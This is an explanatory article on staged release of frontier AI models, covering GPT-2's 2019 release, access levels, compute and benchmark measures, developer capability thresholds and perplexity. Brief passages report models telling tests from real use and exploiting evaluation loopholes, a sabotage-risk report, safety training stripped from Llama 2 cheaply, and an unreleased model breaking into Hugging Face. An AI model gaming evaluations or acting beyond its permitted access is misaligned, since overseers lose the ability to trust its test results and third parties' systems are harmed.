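# Staged release of frontier AI models across capability levels

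## What is staged release by capability level?

In staged release by capability level, an artificial intelligence (AI) developer makes successively stronger models available, publishes test results for each, and keeps the strongest ones on its own computers. Between releases, the developer can watch how people use and misuse a model and add protections before releasing a stronger one. The practice mostly concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability reached so far. OpenAI used the phrase "staged release" in 2019 for its text generator GPT-2, and in 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations before any public release.

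### Weights, access and safeguards

The core of an AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training uses examples to adjust these numbers repeatedly so that the model's outputs improve. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model, or change it through further training, called fine-tuning.

A developer can let others use a model without sharing its weights. Under hosted access, a person using an app or a program using a programming interface (an API) sends a request to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only the answer. Hosted access is called limited access when it is open to selected organisations and general release when it is open to the public. Internal use is the developer's own use of a model before releasing it or without ever releasing it.

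The alternative is an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can undo this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by a large international group of experts, points out that hosting sites can take a model down but can't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The developer also can't fix a flaw for every user at once, as it could if it hosted the model itself, and can only offer an update and hope people install it.

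Safeguards are measures to prevent misuse. Some are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that check requests and answers, or staff and software that monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Once the weights are published, people can run the model without the outside safeguards and train it to stop refusing. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an early example in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing.

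An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A tester might give the model a program with a known security flaw and record whether it finds the flaw. Developers publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The results also help determine a model's capability level, a range of ability that developers define by a measurement or by what the model can do. Many developers also set capability thresholds, points at which their own policies require stronger safeguards.

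### Three meanings of "staged"

People use "staged" to mean three different things. The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical developer that has three models, A, B and C, each clearly stronger than the last.

Suppose the developer releases model A to the public in January, B in July and C the following January. Each model becomes available to everyone at once, and the developer keeps all the weights private. The model released at each stage is more capable than the one before.

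Now suppose C is the only model. Fifty chosen organisations get it in January, paying businesses in March and everybody else in May. The same model reaches more users at each stage.

Or suppose the company makes C more open in stages. The whole public can use it through an app from the first day. Some months later customers can fine-tune it on the company's servers, and a year after that the company publishes the weights.

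A developer can combine all three:

| | January | July | Following January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | General release | General release | Weights published |
| Model B | Still in training | Limited access | General release |
| Model C | Not yet begun | Still in training | Limited access |

In the last column, anyone can download the weakest model (A), anyone can use the middle one (B) through the company, and only selected organisations can use the strongest (C). Staged release by capability level requires only that the models get stronger in steps, that evaluations are published along the way, and that the weights of the strongest model stay private. Limiting access to C is a common extra precaution, and publishing the weights of A is optional.

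The distinction matters because the stages provide different evidence. When fifty organisations use C, the developer learns about C, though from vetted users who are probably well behaved. When the public uses A for six months, the developer learns a lot about A but has to judge how much of it applies to B. Hosted use of any model reveals little about what people would do with the weights on their own machines. Some stages are also easier to reverse than others. The developer can shorten the list of users, or withdraw C and return everyone to B, but it cannot take A back once it is published.

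All three meanings are in current use. Bengio and colleagues define a staged strategy as releasing a model to progressively larger groups. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a report from the United Nations University, uses "staged release" for openness that increases over time. In an April 2023 passage quoted by Willison (2023), Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed releasing progressively stronger models, in a "continuum of incrementally-better AIs", instead of infrequent major upgrades. He suggested deploying successive snapshots of a model from a single training run as one way to do this.

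Real releases tend to mix the meanings. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that its model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening. Selected security partners got access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai thus staged both who could use the model and how open it was, with publication of the weights planned as the last step. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite this release as an example of choosing the right channel for a risky model. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so this is partly the company's view of its own conduct. Under the framework, models with broadly acceptable risk can go straight to open weights, models with unacceptable risk stay unreleased,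 and those in between get a staged or restricted release.

### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) is the best-known classification of release options. It arranges them in six levels, with examples from systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or at most an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
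| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a planned period | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | An app or web page for entering requests | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Access from users' own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Levels lower in the table let outside researchers examine more but give the developer less control. Levels higher in the table also concentrate power over the technology in a few well-funded companies, which Solaiman treats as a real drawback. At the middle levels, a developer can separately choose whether to open hosted, API or downloadable access to everyone or gate it by selecting who gets in. Gates work poorly for downloads because an approved user can pass the file on.

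Staged release fits awkwardly on this scale because the other five levels describe how accessible a model is, while staged release describes how that access changes. Solaiman partly concedes this in a remark about GPT-2, which is classed as "gradual or staged" because of how OpenAI first released it, although by 2023 it could equally have been classed as downloadable. Bengio and colleagues leave staging out of their later list of seven access levels and discuss it separately as a precaution. That seems better. A developer stages a release by moving a model along the scale, or by placing successive models on it, and can stop at any point.

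A developer can also lose control of when a model moves to the next stage. In 2022 Stability AI began offering hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman gives no standard length for a stage but says that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. Z.ai's two weeks were short by that measure, though testing a model's hacking skills is a narrower task than studying its social effects.

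The gradient also has no axis for capability, so a toy model and a frontier model can both sit at "hosted". Solaiman did notice that language models with fewer than six billion parameters (roughly, weights) had mostly gone towards the open end, and more powerful ones towards the closed end. Toh and Jain want to make something like this a rule. They treat how capable a system may become and who may obtain it as separate decisions, and propose three tiers of access. Models for learning would be weak by design and open to all, models for research would require registration and checks that tighten as capability rises, and frontier models would never be downloadable. Regulators would administer these tiers, whereas staged release is usually a developer's own decision.

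A model can also be available to more people than can use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running DeepSeek v3, a leading open-weight model of the time, on one's own machines required eight specialised chips costing about $256,000 in total, not including the servers. A closed model with a good chat page may reach far more people than an open-weight model that is this expensive to run, including people with bad intentions and few technical skills.

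### Do small steps need stages?

Not everyone who worries about AI misuse thinks staging is important. *Staged release*, a post on the forum LessWrong, begins with the complaint that the term had become vague since GPT-2. For models that developers offer only through an API, it lists three possible meanings: releasing a weaker version first, starting with a small number of users, or starting with some functions switched off, such as fine-tuning and plugins.

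The author then gives two reasons for doubt. First, new models rarely advanced the frontier by much, so there was little need to smooth the jump from one to the next. Second, if a developer finds any dangerous capabilities before release, leaves a margin for error, makes its safeguards hard to break and monitors for misuse, then, the author writes, "staged release seems superfluous".

The author qualified both doubts. The author thought small jumps were harmless only because models had not yet shown warning signs of dangerous capabilities, and expected stages to matter more once a modest advance could enable catastrophic misuse. The author also believed no developer was yet doing everything else well. The post ends by tentatively requesting that developers first release frontier models without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (added software that helps a model carry out tasks), or give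 fuller access only to trusted users or to a group small enough to monitor closely.

A reply in the comments accepted part of this. The commenter agreed that a new model needs no stages if it does little that earlier ones could not and has no weaknesses that somewhat broader testing would catch, but did not extend this to large jumps in capability. Staging also implies that a developer does not publish the weights immediately, and the commenter wanted to demand at least that much for any model said to match or exceed the frontier. The commenter criticized companies like X for skipping both this step and testing.

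The exchange dates from a calmer period. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. That is close to the warning sign the post's author was waiting for. Small jumps also add up, so each release may look acceptable compared with the previous one while the total risk climbs. The argument that a careful developer does not need stages is still logically valid, but its condition has become harder to meet. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer has less reason to trust that it found everything before release.

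### The case for the practice

Supporters rarely set out the whole argument for staged release by capability level in one place. The following version is a reconstruction, with four premises:

1. What a developer learns from releasing one model helps it to release the next, stronger one more safely.
2. As long as the weights stay private, the developer can correct a release that goes wrong.
3. Published evaluations let people outside the company judge whether a release is safe enough.
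4. A good reputation can repay the company for the cost of testing and waiting.

Brockman's passage contains the premise about learning. He wanted the technology to have "early and frequent contact with reality" while developers improved it, to avoid unnoticed prediction errors. Solaiman likewise urged researchers to start studying risks on weaker systems, while the stakes were low.

Toh and Jain list what a host can still do to correct problems after release: monitor use, limit how many requests a user sends, detect unusual activity, cut off an account, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. A developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy.

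System cards alone can support the premise about outside judgement, but some people want more than a company's account of its own product. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, a 2026 forum post named after Anthropic's limited-access programme for Mythos, suggests that a standing group of organisations get each new model early and regularly report whether they think it is safe yet. Their reports would be advisory, but over several releases anyone could check which organisations had judged well, and developers and future regulators could weigh their opinions accordingly.

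The same post's author expects developers to care about their reputation and to want to avoid stricter scrutiny, but notes that they also profit directly from releasing models. Bengio and colleagues also list reputation, law and commerce among the pressures that push frontier companies to deploy their models safely.

The premises about learning, correction and outside judgement are reasons for the public to want staged release. The premise about reputation is meant to explain why a company would choose it while competitors move faster. If a better reputation is too weak a reward, staged release could still be worthwhile, but customers or governments would have to insist on it.

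## What did the staged release of GPT-2 show?

In 2019 OpenAI tried to learn from weaker versions of its text generator GPT-2 before publishing a stronger one. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Given a few opening lines, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more, more coherently than any earlier model. It was still weak by today's standards. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) acknowledges that a good sample took a few tries and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

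On 14 February 2019 OpenAI described the full GPT-2 model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, in a paper but published the weights only of a version 8% as large. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), OpenAI was apparently the first major research organisation to give safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret.

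*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account of the decision, drawing on 42 interviews with AI researchers. OpenAI's staff had been playing with the model during 2018, and one recalled people urging them not to release it before the American elections that November. A senior employee told Shevlane that withholding the model was also partly "a symbolic thing", meant to change publishing habits before models became more dangerous. The idea of stages came later. In February 2019 OpenAI called its decision an experiment and promised only to discuss it again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May.

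### Four models in nine months

OpenAI used size as a rough stand-in for ability. It published four versions, each two or three times as large as the last.

| Parameters | Published | What OpenAI had concluded by then |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | The full model's text was good enough to cause concern, but the size of the danger was unclear |
| 355 million | May 2019 | This version was riskier than the first but much less so than the largest, and many groups could already train something similar |
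| 774 million | August 2019 | Readers found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones, detectors were not accurate enough, and more than five groups had replicated the model |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | Readers found the largest model only slightly more credible than the 774-million one, a new detector caught about 95% of its text, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

These are OpenAI's later counts. Its first announcements gave the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

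Each step was an open-weight release, so if people had misused the 355-million-parameter model, OpenAI could only have decided not to publish the next one. The case therefore provides evidence about learning between stages, but hardly any about correcting a release afterwards. OpenAI also eventually published its strongest version, which a developer following present-day practice would keep private.

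### The studies between the steps

In May OpenAI announced that it was sharing the two larger versions with outside researchers, and by August it had four partner institutions. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use it. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined how well detectors worked after the model was fine-tuned on specialised material. OpenAI also wrote a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing models and published it for other organisations to reuse.

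Lawfare credited this arrangement with reducing the advantage that secrecy gives large research institutions over small ones. But there were only four partners, far fewer than the number of researchers who wanted the model. Shevlane found that OpenAI chose to limit the model's spread when this conflicted with giving researchers access.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell compared GPT-2's articles with real ones from the *New York Times*. In one group of readers, 72% judged the generated articles credible, compared with 83% for the newspaper's. To imitate a real disinformation operation, a person selected some of the text during generation, so the result does not measure the model's writing alone. Cornell also surveyed people on the output of different model sizes. On a ten-point credibility scale, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the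 largest 6.91. OpenAI reported these averages in November without giving the number of people surveyed.

Each increase in size roughly doubled the model, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI took the small second gain as a reason to publish, which is the clearest example of evidence from the staged release influencing a decision. That evidence came from testing the strongest model in private, not from watching the public use a weaker one. Extrapolating from the two smaller models would have predicted a bigger gain.

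OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell the largest GPT-2's output from the web pages used to train GPT-2. The detector caught about 95% of the generated text, but at that accuracy most flags can be wrong when machine-written text is rare. If 1% of a website's million posts are machine-written and its detector judges 95% of both kinds correctly, it flags 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 posts by people, so about five flags in six are wrong. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. It also found that larger models' text was harder to detect and that fine-tuning a model made detection harder still.

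The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 that could write propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. Detectors had low accuracy on this text, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a model to generate it. The experiment showed that a group with the model's weights could produce such propaganda, but it did not test whether any group had done so or whether the propaganda would persuade anyone.

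OpenAI also looked for real-world misuse of GPT-2. It found people discussing the model as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It did see useful applications, including code completion and grammar help, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The monitoring was limited because people ran their copies on their own machines, where OpenAI could not watch them, and competent propagandists had no reason to disclose what they were doing. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

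It is hard to tell how much the studies affected OpenAI's release decisions. In August, OpenAI released a model twice the size of the previous one and wrote in the same announcement that research on readers had made it more cautious about releasing language models. It added that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan for the final release, but it did not specify which findings or how much misuse would do so. By November it had further evidence that readers believed the text, that extremists could adapt the model and that detectors were inadequate, and it went ahead with the release. That may well have been right, given what others had published by then. But OpenAI had set no rule in advance for when to stop, so nobody can check whether it timed the releases according to the evidence or a planned timetable.

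### Copies and imitators

Holding back a model only delays access to its abilities until somebody publishes an equivalent. Within days of the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that training a copy would take at least a couple of months and cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate, describes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* how he trained a model the size of the full GPT-2 in about a week on Google's hardware. He decided not to publish it. He thought it would have less impact than OpenAI's original, but explained in *Addendum* that even an imperfect copy might save someone much of the computing needed to train a better one.

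Two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language modelling, chose instead to release their model, which anyone could download by the end of August. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they adapted another project's code, gathered their own web pages and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with about $50,000 worth of computing from Google. On most standard datasets, it predicted text about as well as OpenAI's model.

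By August, NVIDIA had trained a larger GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, and in September Salesforce published CTRL, a text generator with 1.63 billion, all at once. When OpenAI released its own largest version in November, it acknowledged that bigger models were already out. It said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

Some developers followed OpenAI's example. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator HAIM, about the size of the GPT-2 models then public. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, which could write and detect fake news. They published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied for it.

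In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Grover developer Rowan Zellers complained that this arrangement took a lot of time, because the team had to check every applicant, and that the team had made up the rules on its own. The largest Grover had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could build something bigger. Defenders needed the weights because Grover could detect generated articles, recognising GPT-2's with 96% accuracy without any training on them.

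Shevlane calls the staged release of GPT-2 a "partial success". A malicious person would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the largest version. This delay was short, and it depended partly on restraint by people outside OpenAI. Shevlane doubts that a large research field can be relied on to show such restraint, because the work is spread over hundreds of organisations, universities have little power to stop their researchers publishing, and everyone has a strong incentive to publish on a popular topic.

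### Was the danger exaggerated for publicity?

Many researchers thought the release was a publicity stunt. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called it one. Journalists had tried the full model before the announcement, which added to the suspicion. Matt Gardner, a researcher quoted in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, knew of no researchers who had seen it and concluded that OpenAI had intentionally exaggerated the story. According to KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), the supposed motive was that a story about dangerous AI would attract more coverage, which would make OpenAI's safety work look more valuable.

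The digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had published a list of possible harms instead of a rigorous risk assessment. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", in which security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer fixes it. No manufacturer could fix people's readiness to believe false text, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model.

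Another complaint was that other scientists could not check or build on the work. Hugh Zhang argued this in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, and added that deceptive technologies lose much of their power once people know about them, as happened with Photoshop. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. The Brown students' experience supports the point about reproducibility. They tried several times, without success, to ask GPT-2's developers about the model and its evaluation, and never learned whether both groups had filtered their web pages in the same way. Vanya Cohen, one of the two students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

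OpenAI's reply was mostly about the future. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, said the designers of Twitter and Facebook had not considered that they might be changing how people in democracies argue. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. Some outsiders who doubted the immediate danger accepted this argument. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, because the model was so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent.

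Shevlane explains well why the two sides misunderstood each other. A lab can hardly warn that its model is dangerous without implying that the model is a breakthrough, and AI researchers care a great deal about who gets credit for breakthroughs. The interviews suggest that the staged release was probably not just a publicity stunt, since staff had worried about the model for months and the senior employee expected a hostile reaction. But these accounts come from insiders, and OpenAI clearly did want attention for the issue.

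### Why little misuse proves little

The absence of known misuse has several possible explanations. The stages may have given people time to prepare, or misuse may have happened where OpenAI could not see it. GPT-2 may also have been too weak to be worth misusing. Zellers noted that propaganda has to stay on message and that a fake article also needs a headline, a date and an author, and expected that anyone using such models would still need a lot of human labour.

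A similar model released all at once would help separate these explanations, and OpenGPT-2 comes close. Its makers released it in a single step in August, and in November OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests that GPT-2's weakness did more than the staged release to keep harm low. The evidence is thin, because by August people had been hearing warnings about such models for six months, and OpenAI had only a few more months to notice any harm.

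In an essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark later compared the question of timing to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen but is still unlikely to get the date right. Willison noted that by then, training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost around $20.

GPT-2 was also unusually easy to release in stages. Shevlane points out that a lab has to identify an ability that is both risky and not yet widely available, which is difficult when most progress comes in small increments. In early 2019, writing coherent text was such an ability, but text classification was not, because public models such as Google's BERT were already about as good at it. OpenAI therefore had little to gain by withholding GPT-2 to prevent uses such as automated surveillance, even if that was a serious risk of language models in general.

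### The move to hosted access

After releasing GPT-2's weights, OpenAI kept those of its next model, GPT-3, private. It announced GPT-3 in 2020 and that June began offering access through an API, at first to a limited group of users. The API let OpenAI monitor users and cut them off. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, which also made it too large for two students with donated computing to reproduce.

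The trade-off was that outside researchers could do only what the API allowed with GPT-3, whereas GPT-2's weights had let them examine the model's internals and fine-tune it as they liked. Zellers had warned in 2019 that letting researchers probe a model without its weights would probably either fail to stop misuse or hamper work on defences.

Shevlane compared the two releases with a third experiment, in which AI conferences introduced ethics requirements for papers. Of the three, the API gave the developer the most responsibility for its technology's effects on society and departed furthest from scientific publishing. In April 2025, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, announced plans for an open language model and called it "our first since GPT-2" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

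## How is a capability level defined and measured?

OpenAI staged GPT-2 by parameter count, which was a fair guide to ability because the four versions differed in little except size. Parameter count is a poor guide when comparing models that different companies built in different years. With better data and training methods, a new model can be smaller than an old one and much more capable, and companies rarely disclose how large their frontier models are. Developers and governments now rely instead on training compute, combined benchmark scores, tests for particular dangers, and how well a model predicts text. These measures can rank the same models differently, so the choice of measure affects which model counts as a step up in capability.

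### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers find it convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise, and California's SB 53 counts a model as frontier above 10²⁶.

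The weakness of measuring capability by compute is that developers get more ability from the same compute as their methods improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, gives the example of a developer that, in an ordinary year, triples both its compute and its algorithmic efficiency, meaning the ability it gets per operation. The new model is about as good as if the developer had used nine times the compute with the old methods. After two such years, the developer's effective compute has grown 81-fold (9 × 9), but a regulator who counts operations sees only a ninefold increase. A developer that stayed just below a fixed compute limit could still triple its effective compute every year.

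A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, commented in a personal capacity that efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). This matters for anyone who wants to slow AI development.

Agreeing on which computing to count is also hard. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. They look for a definition that would slow progress, that companies could not evade by relabelling their work, and that experts would apply consistently. Counting everything a company does would meet all three conditions, but it would restrict safety research and outside access to models. So they exclude some kinds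 of work and accept that their definition will still cover some harmless projects.

Compute works reasonably well for deciding which companies a rule should cover, but it is much less useful to a developer that needs to know whether its next model requires stronger safeguards.

### Combined benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each benchmark covers only a few skills, so researchers combine many into an index. The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic uses a similar score called the AECI.

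These indices usually use a statistical model that gives each AI system an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. In a simple version, the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). A system whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%, one that is one unit stronger 73%, and one that is two units stronger 88%. The model can be used to compare systems tested on different benchmarks, but its units, like IQ points, depend on the statistical assumptions. An index can show that one system is ahead of another, but a ten-point gain at the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as a ten-point gain lower down.

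The result also depends on which benchmarks are included. Epoch AI used four metrics to check whether AI progress had sped up. Three showed a speed-up around the time developers began training models to reason at length. The fourth, an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed none. This may be because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not recently been training models for such conditions.

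Benchmarks also saturate, which means they can't separate the best models once those models all score near 100%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported for METR that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR expresses progress as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a professional's work, that an AI agent completes half the time. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) puts the current doubling time of this horizon at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. To keep up, testers would need tasks ten times as long every year, and they would need professionals to do the tasks to show how long each one takes.

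An overall score can also hide uneven abilities. A model that is average at most tasks but exceptional at hacking may rank below a safer model that is good at most tasks, which is why developers' own safety policies mostly assess each danger separately.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. California requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The EU's code of practice calls for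 measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

Here is one threshold from each of three leading developers:

| Policy | Danger | A model crosses the threshold if |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Automated AI research | It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation |
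| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, "High" level | It gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "uplift level 1" | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI |

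A fixed baseline, such as 2021 in the table, keeps small improvements from adding up unnoticed. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons similarly uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as its baseline. But the companies chose different baselines, and "meaningful" help and "severe" harm are matters of judgement, so two companies could test equally capable models and disagree about whether they cross the threshold.

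Anthropic defines its threshold for AI research more quantitatively, as a doubling of the pace of progress. This means achieving in one year what would otherwise take two, so the developer in the example above would need an 81-fold effective gain in a year instead of a ninefold one. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much AI help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, caused the doubling. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because doubling the input does not necessarily double the progress.

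A threshold based on how much AI speeds up AI progress still requires an estimate of how fast AI would have advanced without that help, which nobody can observe. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold, being able to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". So it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

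### From test to release

Whatever the danger, a threshold rule works in much the same way:

1. **Test.** Staff give the model tasks related to the danger and try to get its best performance, for example by letting it reason in writing first or by counting the best of several attempts. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out these basic techniques. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.
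2. **Compare.** Experts judge whether the results reach the threshold. If they cannot rule it out, a cautious developer treats the model as if it had crossed.
3. **Add safeguards.** OpenAI requires robust protections before it releases a model at the High level. At the higher Critical level, where a model could create a new kind of threat with no precedent, it requires them during development as well. For models that could help make known weapons, Anthropic's safeguards include filters on requests and answers, payments to people who report ways around them, and security for the weights.
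4. **Release or hold.** If the safeguards reduce the risk enough, the developer releases the model. If not, it adds more, restricts access or keeps the model back.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag cybersecurity exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find hidden text. By November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had reached 76%. OpenAI then began to plan as though each new model could reach the High level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

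In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, Astra. It had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High or lower. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. It also tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of models inside its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Critical level calls for such precautions during development.

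OpenAI may not have acted only because of the threshold. It was also responding to a recent incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also announced it was rewriting the framework. A company that writes its own thresholds can revise them just as its models reach them. OpenAI may have good reasons to do so, since it wrote the first version in 2023, well before any model was this capable, but such revisions make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company followed its own rule.

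Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules too. It says in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, but admits that people may disagree about what counts as strong. It addresses the full recommendations to the whole industry and no longer promises to follow them on its own. It has also withdrawn an earlier pledge to pause.

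### Pretraining loss and perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to measure a model's underlying intelligence. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning and other methods to turn it into a helpful assistant or a good programmer. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the intelligence comes mostly from pretraining and that the later methods harness it.

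The measure is pretraining loss. Developers split a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss is their average, 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

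A model can predict memorised text without understanding it, so it is important to test on text the model has not seen. OpenAI uses its own source code. In a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, its staff said this code is not available outside the company and joked that a model is its loss on the code.

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses going back to GPT-3.5. KIberblick and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) give the main figures. The perplexities below are converted from these losses using natural logarithms, the usual convention for training loss.

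| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful reasoning in writing |
| Current models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

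From GPT-3.5 to the model that solved open problems, perplexity fell by only about a fifth, and the typical probability the model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. (If the logarithms were to base 2, the perplexities would be 1.99 and 1.69.) Evidently, small changes in perplexity can accompany large changes in ability. Much of any program is easy to predict, so the improvement probably comes largely from a minority of difficult tokens.

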